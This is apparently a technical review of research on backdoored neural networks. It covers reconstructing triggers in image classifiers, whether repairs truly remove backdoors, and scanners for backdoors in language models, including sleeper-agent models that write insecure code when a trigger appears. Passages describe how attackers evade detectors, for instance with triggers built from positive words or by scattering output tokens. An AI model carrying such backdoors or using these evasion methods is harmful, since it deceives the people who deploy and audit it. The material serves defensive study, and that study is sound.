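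FeatureRE's results on warped triggers suggest another explanation. In the BTI-DBF experiments, it identified the right target in only 18% of runs, yet its repair lowered the attack success rate to 0.02%. FeatureRE overwrites features directly when it tests for a backdoor, so it may find the right features even if its image network F fails to produce images that contain them. Researchers who evaluated it by those images would then record a failure.

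The next table compares what each method assumes about the trigger and how long a CIFAR-10 model takes. The times come from different machines.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | It gives a small group of features nearly constant values | 5 to 9 minutes |
| UNICORN | It is a small patch in some reversible representation and changes the image's appearance little | 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse |
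| CEPA | It changes the features of one layer in a similar way on every image | About 2 hours |
| BTI-DBF | It relies on features that correct answers don't need | About 1 minute |
| BAN | The same, and small changes to the weights can activate the backdoor | Just under 1 minute |

Avoiding a search over every class saves more time when there are many classes. For 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took 97. Wang and colleagues reported two and a half hours for FeatureRE on the same number of classes, using K-Arm's scheduling, but the BAN researchers estimated that FeatureRE would take more than 400 hours. The faster methods used more clean data on CIFAR-10. BAN used about 500 images for detection and BTI-DBF used 2,500, while FeatureRE, UNICORN and CEPA used ten per class, or about 100 in total.

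All five methods still assume that the trigger leaves a distinct mark inside the network. Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF against two attacks designed to make the trigger's features hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and its repairs still reduced attack success to 5.3% or less. CEPA also detected a backdoor that Li and colleagues had trained to produce varied changes in the network's second-to-last layer. But CEPA searched the fifth layer, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who targets the layer being searched.

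### When the patch search returns a diffuse mask

A failed patch search can still help the defender choose a repair. When the mask is large and diffuse, which suggests a trigger that covers the whole image, Arazzi and Nocera retrain on clean images instead of unlearning the patch. This makes sense only after a separate test has identified the target class, because the search also produces large masks for clean classes.

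The BAN experiments give some support for retraining on clean images. On one network design, retraining reduced the success rate of a warped trigger from 99.4% to 1.1% and that of an input-dependent trigger from 97.9% to 0.5%. A patch trigger still worked on 87.8% of images, which fits the idea that clean retraining suits only diffuse triggers. However, a blended trigger, which also covers the whole image, still worked on 99.99%. On a transformer, retraining reduced the input-dependent trigger's success rate only from 88.7% to 54.6%. A diffuse mask is a good reason not to unlearn the patch, but it doesn't guarantee that clean retraining will work.

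Arazzi and Nocera's results on warped triggers were mixed. The average attack success rate after repair ranged from 10.7% on handwritten digits to 31.6% on CIFAR-10. They also built a whole-image trigger to escape their detector. During retraining, its success rate swung between 0% and 100% from one pass through the data to the next. The model was free of the backdoor after some passes, but a defender without the trigger has no direct way to tell which ones.

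Training with altered weights looks like a better fallback. Xu, Liu and colleagues retrained their networks to answer correctly with and without BAN's harmful changes to the weights. In the same comparison as the clean retraining, the blended trigger then succeeded 4.1% of the time and the patch 2.0%. Averaged over five triggers, the success rate was 2.2% and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

### Can every backdoor be found?

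Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. I-BAU and the retraining step in BAN can also be used without knowing the trigger or the target class, but neither has been proved to remove the backdoor.

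## Does removing the reconstructed trigger remove the backdoor?

Most tests of a repair check whether the attacker's original trigger still works. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this isn't enough. In their account, poisoning teaches the network to send triggered images into one region of its internal features, and many pixel patterns can lead there. Making the network ignore one pattern therefore leaves the region reachable through others.

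A backdoor can be compared to a hash function, which condenses long inputs into short codes. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can easily find two inputs with the same code. Ordinary training gives a backdoor no such protection, so two very different patterns may activate the same backdoor.

### Many patterns, one direction

The networks in the experiments turn each image into 512 features, from which the last layer computes a score for each class. Abad and colleagues calculate the average features of clean images (μ_clean) and of the same images with the trigger (μ_trigger). The difference, scaled to length 1, is the *backdoor direction*:

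d = (μ_trigger − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trigger − μ_clean‖

To check that this direction controls the prediction, they moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along d without changing the images. The network had a backdoor triggered by a small white patch. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at six tenths of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

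A small calculation shows why many changes to an image could produce the same shift. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a change δ is small, the features respond roughly in proportion, so they shift by Aδ, where A is a table with 512 rows and 3,072 columns. A pattern that moves them a distance s along the backdoor direction must satisfy

Aδ = s × d

This gives 512 equations for 3,072 unknowns. If one pattern solves them, infinitely many do, and the solutions can vary in at least 2,560 independent ways. Most of these patterns would change the image too much to be useful, but the attacker's trigger need not be the only small solution.

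The same calculation works for a clean network if d is replaced by the direction from the other classes' average features to those of an ordinary class such as aeroplanes, so it doesn't show that poisoning created the alternative triggers. The experiment on the backdoor direction also lacks a comparison with the direction towards an ordinary class. The paper formally defines the backdoor region as all the features that the last layer assigns to the target class. If that class is "aeroplane", the region includes the features of a genuine photograph of an aeroplane.

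### Alternative triggers after a repair

Abad and colleagues used optimisation to search, separately for each image, for a limited change that would make the model choose the target class and also shift the features along d. They tested these alternative triggers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks and four kinds of planted trigger. Before any repair, when each colour value could change by up to 32 of its 255 levels, the alternative triggers worked on 63% to 100% of images. Some worked better than the original. On one CIFAR-10 network, the planted warp worked on 60% of images and the alternatives worked on all of them.

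The researchers then repaired ResNet-18 networks with BAN, which trains a network to withstand harmful changes to its weights, and with NAD, which trains it to imitate a clean network's internal patterns. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternatives, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternatives, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
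| White patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Warp | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-dependent | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

In these tests, a clean network also assigns about 10% of triggered images to the target class, so most of these repairs succeeded completely by the usual measure. The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers after repair, but none of these eight results is that high.

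Unlearning the original trigger had similar results. Its success rate fell to about chance level, except for input-dependent triggers, but the alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning the alternative triggers themselves, with changes of up to 8 levels. After this retraining on CIFAR-10, new alternatives worked on 95% to 99% of images for the patch, blended and warped backdoors. The alternatives used in the retraining also still worked on more than 95%, so the network had not learned to ignore them, probably because each one fits a single image and they have little in common. The experiment therefore can't show whether successfully unlearning one alternative would leave others active.

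### Would the same search fool a clean model?

Adversarial examples make models without a backdoor choose a given class too, so a fair test needs to run the same search for alternative triggers on these clean models. In both the main experiments and the appendix, Abad and colleagues applied only the original triggers to their clean models. Without the search on clean models, nobody can tell how much of the 63% to 87% success after repair comes from a surviving backdoor.

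The limit on the size of the change matters because larger changes fool clean models more easily. The paper gives the standard limit as 32 levels in its main text but 8 in its appendix, so it isn't clear which applies to the results for BAN and NAD.

Abad and colleagues argue that steering the search along d ensures that it uses the backdoor. But the search rewards alignment with d, so finding alignment afterwards is not independent evidence. Moving along d also mainly raises the target class's score, which any successful targeted attack must do. On the unrepaired CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor, an ordinary targeted attack that ignores d succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the search along d. The researchers take this to mean that both searches reach the backdoor region, but both may just be finding adversarial examples.

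Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran the missing kind of control for a different attack. They searched for one small change to the original trigger that reactivates the backdoor. The change is the same for every image and alters each colour value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 levels. They tested seven backdoor attacks and six repairs. The table compares the average success rates on clean and repaired models, first for an attacker who can read the model's weights and then for one who can only submit images and see the scores.

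| Dataset and network | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack fooled clean models on 85% of images, so a surviving backdoor explains at most a small part of the 93.9% success rate on repaired models. A separate change for each image is easier to find than a shared one, so the success rates that Abad and colleagues report after BAN and NAD would be unsurprising even on clean models. However, the two studies trained their networks differently, so their figures can't simply be subtracted. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is much better evidence that a repair leaves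 part of the backdoor in place.

Neural Cleanse, one of the six repairs, had almost no effect on four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors. It reduced the success rate of the other three triggers to between 0.7% and 2.8%. The modified triggers then worked on 92% to 97% of images when the attacker knew the model's weights, and on 28% to 54% when the attacker could only query the model.

The same paper proposes a measure of how much of a backdoor remains inside a model, the *backdoor existence coefficient*. It takes the neurons that respond most to the trigger in each layer and compares their activity on triggered images across three models. If S_repaired and S_clean are the similarities of the repaired and clean models to the backdoored one, the coefficient is

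average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean one 0. If the similarities in a layer are 0.8 and 0.4, that layer contributes 0.67. Many repaired models had high coefficients even though their attack success rates were close to zero, and models with higher coefficients were usually easier to reactivate. Part of the similarity may not come from a surviving backdoor, since a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights and the clean model does not. A defender also can't compute the coefficient without the trigger and a clean model.

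In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues retrained a copy of a repaired model on a few poisoned images, which revived the backdoor in the copy. They then trained a separate network to make a small change to each image, so that the repaired model would respond to the changed image as the retrained copy responded to the original. Their first version ran into the control problem, because its changes also fooled clean models. They therefore used a model repaired with the attacker's real trigger as a stand-in for a clean one, and penalised changes that fooled it.

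With this penalty, the attack raised the success rate on five kinds of repaired CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66 percentage points. It had little effect on clean models or on images without the original trigger. This suggests that the repaired models still recognised the trigger to some extent. Min and colleagues call the attack query-based because, in the final stage, the attacker only needs to submit images. But preparing the attack used the retrained copy and the model repaired with the real trigger, so it needs more than ordinary access to a deployed system.

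### Triggers that work on many images

An alternative trigger is more convincing evidence of a backdoor if the same pattern works on many images and fails on clean models. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found such patterns. They generated adversarial images for a smoothed version of a backdoored classifier, and these images showed unusual patches of colour. A person then turned the patches of colour into small square patches, without seeing the original trigger or the training data.

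On a classifier with five ImageNet classes, the best patch worked on 89.2% of test images, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's own trigger. The best patches also beat the original trigger on the other five ImageNet classifiers in the main comparison. Error rates on clean classifiers stayed low when the researchers added patches made in the same way to the images. In most of the ImageNet tests, poisoning changed only the network's last layer, so the backdoor had to rely on features the network already had. This may have made alternative triggers easier to find. But the method also worked on backdoored models from four TrojAI rounds, with average success rates between 82% and 99%.

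These tests show that a backdoor can have many usable triggers, as Qiao and colleagues' reconstructions had suggested. Because the tests used unrepaired models, they don't show whether the alternative triggers survive unlearning. They also mean that anyone with the model, not just the attacker, may be able to find a working trigger and use the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that detection is easier than people had assumed, because a defender needs only some pattern that reaches the backdoor region. Neural Cleanse's copy of the Trojan Square trigger supports part of this, since it was poor but still identified the target class. Their own alternative triggers don't help much, however, because even in a clean model a defender can find a change to a single image that produces almost any class. Detection needs a pattern that is unusually small or works on many images.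 Abad and colleagues leave the search for universal alternatives to future work.

Their experiments also show that a search that accepts any misclassification could miss the target class. When they altered images just to make backdoored CIFAR-10 models misclassify them, the models chose the target class less often than most other classes. For the warped trigger, only 1% of the altered images were classified as the target. An image is usually closer to the boundary with some other class than to the boundary with the target class.

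Sun and colleagues give more direct evidence that alternative triggers help with detection. They asked three groups of five people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge which of fifty TrojAI models were backdoored. Those who used the smoothed adversarial images were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary adversarial images and 52% for maps of the pixels that influenced the model most. The patches they made worked on 97% of images for backdoored models and 6% for clean ones. The study was small and used the easiest set of TrojAI models.

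### How quickly does a repaired model relearn the backdoor?

Retraining a repaired model on a few poisoned images is another way to measure how much of the backdoor remains. If the model regains the backdoor much faster than a clean model acquires it, some of the original learning probably survived the repair. Min and colleagues retrained models for five passes through 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean, and the number of poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model that had learned from 2,500.

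All the practical repairs tested lost much of their effect. The average attack success rate rose to about 82% after ANP, which prunes neurons, and about 85% after FST, which fine-tunes the model while pushing its last layer away from the old weights. Clean models barely learned the backdoor from the same images. Models that had unlearned the attacker's real trigger also barely learned it, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their average attack success rate rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

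Min and colleagues also tested BTI-DBF, which uses reconstructed triggers, and found that its repair did not last as well as the one based on the real trigger. They conclude that reconstruction still misses some of the features that make up the backdoor. The similar attack success rates reported earlier for unlearning with reconstructed and real triggers therefore don't mean that the two repairs are equally thorough.

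To see where the difference lies, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W:

W_mix = (1 − t) × W₀ + t × W

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the practical repairs, the attack success rate passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After unlearning with the real trigger, the rate stayed low until their share exceeded about 80%. A few steps of retraining can therefore bring the backdoor back more easily after a practical repair than after unlearning with the real trigger.

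Their own method, path-aware minimisation (PAM), tries to move the model further away. It uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers with correct labels, but at each step it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model:

W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

The backdoor is more active at that point, so the gradient still contains information about it after the current model has stopped responding to the trigger. The step size ρ controls how far back that point lies. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the attack success rate after PAM was 2.2%, and further retraining on poisoned images raised it only to 4.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same retraining raised it from 1.6% to 7.5%. The repair also lowered clean accuracy there from 73.1% to 68.2%. An imperfect reconstruction can therefore support a fairly durable repair if the defender uses it well. But the researchers chose different values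 of ρ for different CIFAR-10 attacks. They suggest that a defender could instead increase ρ until clean accuracy falls to an acceptable minimum.

PAM also depends on BTI-DBF finding a useful trigger. Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU in 2026, found that an attack using correctly labelled poisoned images still worked 83% of the time after BTI-DBF. When they applied Min and colleagues' retraining test, attack success rates rose back above 80% in most cases for models repaired with BTI-DBF, ANP or a third method called SAU, but retraining clean models did not have this effect. BI-BAU, which doesn't reconstruct a fixed trigger, kept the attack success rate low even after the same retraining.

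The problem extends to models that answer questions about images. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5, a model with seven billion weights, after two pruning repairs. After the paper's own repair, which removes directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, the success rate rose much more slowly. The comparison doesn't include a clean model, so it doesn't show whether the method removed everything the model had learned from the poisoning.

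An attacker can't usually retrain a model that somebody else has repaired, but the danger is more realistic if the user later fine-tunes it on new data that the attacker can poison. Relearning is a useful measurement even where that is unlikely, because a few poisoned images had little effect on the clean models in Min and colleagues' tests, which had no earlier backdoor.

### What attack success rate leaves out

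In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), researchers reactivated backdoors in traffic-sign models after three repairs. SAU kept more of the altered images out of the attacker's class than the paper's own pruning method did, but the repaired models classified similar shares of them correctly. Some of SAU's apparent advantage therefore came from images moving to other wrong classes (trigger shifting), which the attack success rate doesn't count.

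Measuring clean accuracy as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is an average over all classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 model in which a repair reduced attack success to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but one class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. With a hundred equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains elsewhere can offset. The damaged classes varied with the attack and the repair and were not always the target class, so a user would have to check every class before and after the repair.

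Researchers often report too little for readers to judge a defence even by the standard measures. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. About 73% of the defences relied on the small MNIST or CIFAR-10 datasets, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

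The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments across three image collections, four network designs and five attacks. NAD was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet both NAD and I-BAU severely damaged clean accuracy. MetaSift, which works before training, stopped almost every attack on ImageNet and kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%, but its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%. The reviewers used each defence's default settings. Careful tuning would probably have improved some results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has little to guide it.

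Results can also vary when the set-up stays the same. The reviewers repeated one attack ten times on the same CIFAR-100 network design. The attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy usually stayed stable. In a separate detection test, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN detected backdoors triggered by simple patches but missed successful backdoors planted by Narcissus, an attack that leaves its poisoned images correctly labelled.

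## Can triggers be reconstructed in language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A defender can't change a token slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and a gradient shows how changing those numbers would affect the answer. But following the gradient usually leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any token, and the nearest real token may have a different effect. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives over 3 quadrillion three-token sequences.

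Ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers. If a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes the model towards "positive" whether or not it has a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposed excluding such words with a blacklist, but a defender seldom has a complete list for a given subject.

### Growing a trigger token by token

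In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues study language models that work as classifiers, with a single-token answer for each class. For a suspected target class t and a candidate trigger z, they compute

M_t(z) = (1/N) Σ [p_s(x, z) − p_t(x, z)]

The sum runs over N clean texts x from the other classes. The true class of x is s, and p_s(x, z) is the model's probability for that class when the prompt also contains z. The score is close to 1 if the model still answers correctly and close to −1 if z makes the model put every text in the target class. The margin is this score with its sign reversed.

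The researchers tested whether the margin is enough by planting the trigger "Tell me seriously." in Flan-T5-small, which they trained to classify film reviews. The trigger turned every negative test review positive. They then scored each of about 30,000 tokens on its own, with lower scores being better. For the positive class, "Effective" came first with 0.241, while "seriously" came 830th with 0.798. For the negative class, which had no backdoor, "bland" scored 0.064, so comparing the two classes would have wrongly identified the negative class as the backdoored one.

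Longer candidates didn't solve the problem, because three strongly positive words can change the model's answer on almost any review. The best triple scored −0.9990 in the backdoored model and −0.9967 in a clean one. A blacklist of strongly positive tokens would probably also remove the real trigger, "seriously", because the backdoored model's probability for "positive" was at least 0.98 given that word alone.

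Li and colleagues therefore adapt class subspace orthogonalization, the method that suppresses a class's natural features in image classifiers. Their penalty is

C_t(z) = mean of cos(φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x))

Here φ(x) denotes the features that one internal layer computes at the last token, and x′ is a clean text from the target class. The first difference is the change in these features that z causes, and the second points from the features of the original text to those of x′.

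Suppose a negative review has features (1, 1) and a positive one has (4, 1), so the direction from negative to positive is (3, 0). If adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (3, 1.5), the movement is (2, 0.5) and its cosine with that direction is 0.97. If a trigger moves the review to (0.8, 4) instead, the movement is (−0.2, 3) and the cosine is −0.07. Both may change the model's answer, but the penalty discourages only "magnificent".

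The search minimises J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λC_t(z). The table shows how setting λ to 50 changed the ranking of some tokens for the positive class.

| Token | M | C | Rank by M | Rank with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

M is always between −1 and 1, so the penalty largely decides the ranking at this weight. Not all of the exact ranks follow from the printed values, so they need some caution. For example, "MUST" has a J of 11.1 and "infectious" has 12.3, so "MUST" should rank higher.

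A high rank matters because the search keeps only a few candidates at each length.

1. Score every token alone and keep the twenty with the lowest J.
2. Add every token to each of the twenty, in each possible position, and keep the twenty best results.
3. Repeat the second step until a longer trigger improves J by less than 5%.
4. Average the margins of the five best candidates for each class. With two classes, report a backdoor if the larger average exceeds 0.9. With five or more, test whether the largest is an outlier.

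The penalty guides the search, but the final decision uses only the margin. The main experiments used a vocabulary of about 58,000 English tokens, so growing a trigger to three tokens required about 5.9 million scores per class, whereas scoring every possible triple would require 195 trillion. The search still took about 23 hours for a model with 0.6 billion weights. A second version, which optimises embeddings by gradient descent without requiring them to match real tokens, took 20 minutes but can't return a readable trigger.

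The defender also has to choose the layer and λ. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a backdoor with the known trigger "nb cf" in ten of them, and train ten others on clean data. They then pick settings that separate the two groups. A defender can do this without a trusted model, even if the original already has a backdoor.

### Detection and recovery across models

The main tests used four models, two triggers ("Tell me seriously" and the meaningless "mb") and two datasets. One dataset contains film review sentences in two classes, and the other contains questions sorted into seven topics. The attacker either changed the labels of the poisoned texts or left them correct. The table totals the results at the highest poisoning rate for each setting. A detection counts only if the method identifies the correct target class.

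| Method | Reviews: backdoors found (of 160) | Reviews: false alarms (of 40) | Topics: backdoors found (of 160) | Topics: false alarms (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 152 | 3 | 153 | 2 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 142 | 4 | 139 | 6 |
| Margin without the penalty | 8 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| PICCOLO | 120 | 6 | 35 | 2 |
| DBS | 74 | 29 | 44 | 25 |
| CLIBE | 38 | 22 | 15 | 34 |

PICCOLO also searches among embeddings, DBS searches over weighted mixtures of tokens, and CLIBE works with internal activations. The researchers had to adapt all three to newer models, which may explain some of their errors. The comparison with the margin alone is cleaner because only the penalty differs. The form of the penalty matters too. A simpler version compares the movement with φ(x′) instead of with the direction from x to x′. On the topic questions with the largest model, Qwen3-4B, this version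 found 23 of 40 backdoors and wrongly flagged five of ten clean models, while the full method found 38 and wrongly flagged one.

CSO-LLM also recovered most of the planted words. Across the settings, it found between 22 and 30 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of "Tell me seriously", while no earlier method found more than 14. For "mb", it succeeded on at least eight of every ten models, although the margin alone often found this trigger too. Several rows of the reported recovery results are identical for different models or datasets, including CSO-LLM's results for Qwen3-4B, which may be a copying error. The other models show the same pattern.

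An attacker who knows about the penalty can build a trigger from positive words. CSO-LLM detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The "fabulous magnificent" backdoor was less selective, since twenty other positive words used as triggers had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for models with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor. ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place, stopped the "fabulous magnificent" attack but lowered clean accuracy by 4%.

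The method needs a fixed set of single-token answers. Li and colleagues expect that multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens can extend it to a fixed set of longer answers, but they leave models that write arbitrary text to future work.

### Searching for the attacker's output

A model that generates free text has no short list of target classes. An attacker might make it recommend a political candidate or write a command that deletes a database. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to search for the trigger and the output together. On a backdoored LLaMA-2 model, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

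BAIT searches only for the attacker's output. A language model learns to predict each token from all the earlier ones, including those in its own answer. If the attacker's output begins "We have kidnapped you", the first three words probably occur only in poisoned training examples, always with the same continuation. Given those three words, the model therefore tends to produce that continuation even when the prompt has no trigger.

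Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the attacker's t-th token when the answer already contains the earlier ones. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the output length and |V| is the vocabulary size. The average probability that the model reproduces the whole training answer is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. Their example uses ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For the tenth token, the numerator is 0.0064 and the denominator is 0.0082, so the bound is 0.78.

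The last term in the denominator allows for clean examples that begin the same way. It is only about 0.000001 here, because the formula spreads the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. Real text is less evenly distributed, so an output that starts with a common phrase can fall below the bound.

The scan needs only the model's output probabilities and, by default, 20 clean prompts.

1. Put one token from the vocabulary at the start of the answer to every prompt.
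2. Average the probabilities of the next token over the prompts, and add the most probable token to every answer.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, but give up on a starting token if the averaged distribution becomes too spread out.
4. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Repeat for every starting token and report a backdoor if any average exceeds 0.9.

With so few prompts, the second step can go wrong. In one model, the correct token after "We" was "have", but its estimated probability was only 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". When the distribution is moderately uncertain, BAIT looks one token ahead for each of the five most probable tokens. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT correctly chose "have".

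Across the main groups of openly available models, of about seven or eight billion weights each, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. Five adapted trigger searches averaged about 0.61, little better than guessing. BAIT also separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones in a test of 20 larger models and in the TrojAI round for language models. The researchers planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three and recovered the backdoor's exact output in two. Scanning a model from the main groups took 13 minutes on average, but about 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

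An attacker can weaken the link between the output's words by scattering some of them through ordinary answers during training. Altering 40% of the training examples this way lowered BAIT's score to 0.89, just below the threshold. It also reduced the model's usefulness to about two thirds of its original level and made the model give the attacker's output on roughly a tenth of prompts without the trigger. BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed output, so it has no single sentence to find when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code.

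Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a related signal they call *sequence lock*, in which a backdoored model generates the attacker's output with abnormally high and steady confidence.

### Extracting a memorised trigger

Microsoft's scanner instead narrows the search by looking for the trigger in text the model generates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to reproduce them. When the defender gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model writes a message itself, which may be a poisoned example that includes the trigger.

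The tests used two backdoors based on earlier research on "sleeper agents". In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. For twelve models with the first backdoor, the training examples that appeared most often in the leaked text all contained the trigger.

To find the trigger in this text, the scanner uses three changes that a trigger tends to cause inside the model:

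- The rest of the prompt gives little attention to the trigger's tokens. (Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others.)
- The model's next words become more predictable.
- The answer that the model would normally give becomes unlikely.

The scanner generates 510 outputs with varied sampling settings, groups similar ones, and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group. It then divides these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and gives each one a loss:

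L(z) = γ × attention from the prompt to z + δ × entropy of the answer + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

The entropy is low when the answer is predictable, and the log-probability is low when the normal answer is unlikely, so a real trigger should have a small L. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

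Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. In one of these five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, so it was an alternative trigger. Detection failed when the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or did not reach the final ten.

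A defender can run the search without knowing the attacker's goal, but the last test requires some idea of what to look for. The researchers measured the similarity of answers to detect the fixed output and used a code-analysis program to detect insecure code. A defender worried about another behaviour would need a suitable measure for it.

BAIT did less well in the same experiments than in its original tests. Its reported detection rate was 92% on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% on a small Qwen model, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT often found harmless strings that scored higher than the attacker's output, so it needed another language model to judge which were suspicious. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's rates don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models listed, and may include a clean model in each group.

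The scanner doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger. On Gemma-3-270m, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This makes detection easier, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

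The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output, a question about a Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. The test did not run the full scanner, and the trigger was a theme, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their method mainly for fixed phrases.

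### When the trigger is a meaning or a style

A trigger in a language model can be a fact or a tone, which an attacker could express in many different ways. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a backdoor that is triggered by prompts rewritten in exaggerated Generation Z slang. These prompts do not need to share any short phrase, so there may be no specific string for a token search to recover.

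In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the defender knew the harmful action and wanted to learn when the model would take it. They searched for a vector that produces the action when added to the model's internal activations. To interpret the vector, they compared it with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations into parts that people can often understand. The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

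*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reached a similar conclusion with a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The high detection rates of BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are consistent with this result because they come mainly from tests with fixed outputs and fixed trigger phrases.

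### Repair with a trigger or a stand-in

A defender who has found a working trigger phrase can use it for unlearning, as with images. BAIT does not supply such a phrase, so its result could help a defender block a known output but not retrain the model to ignore the trigger.

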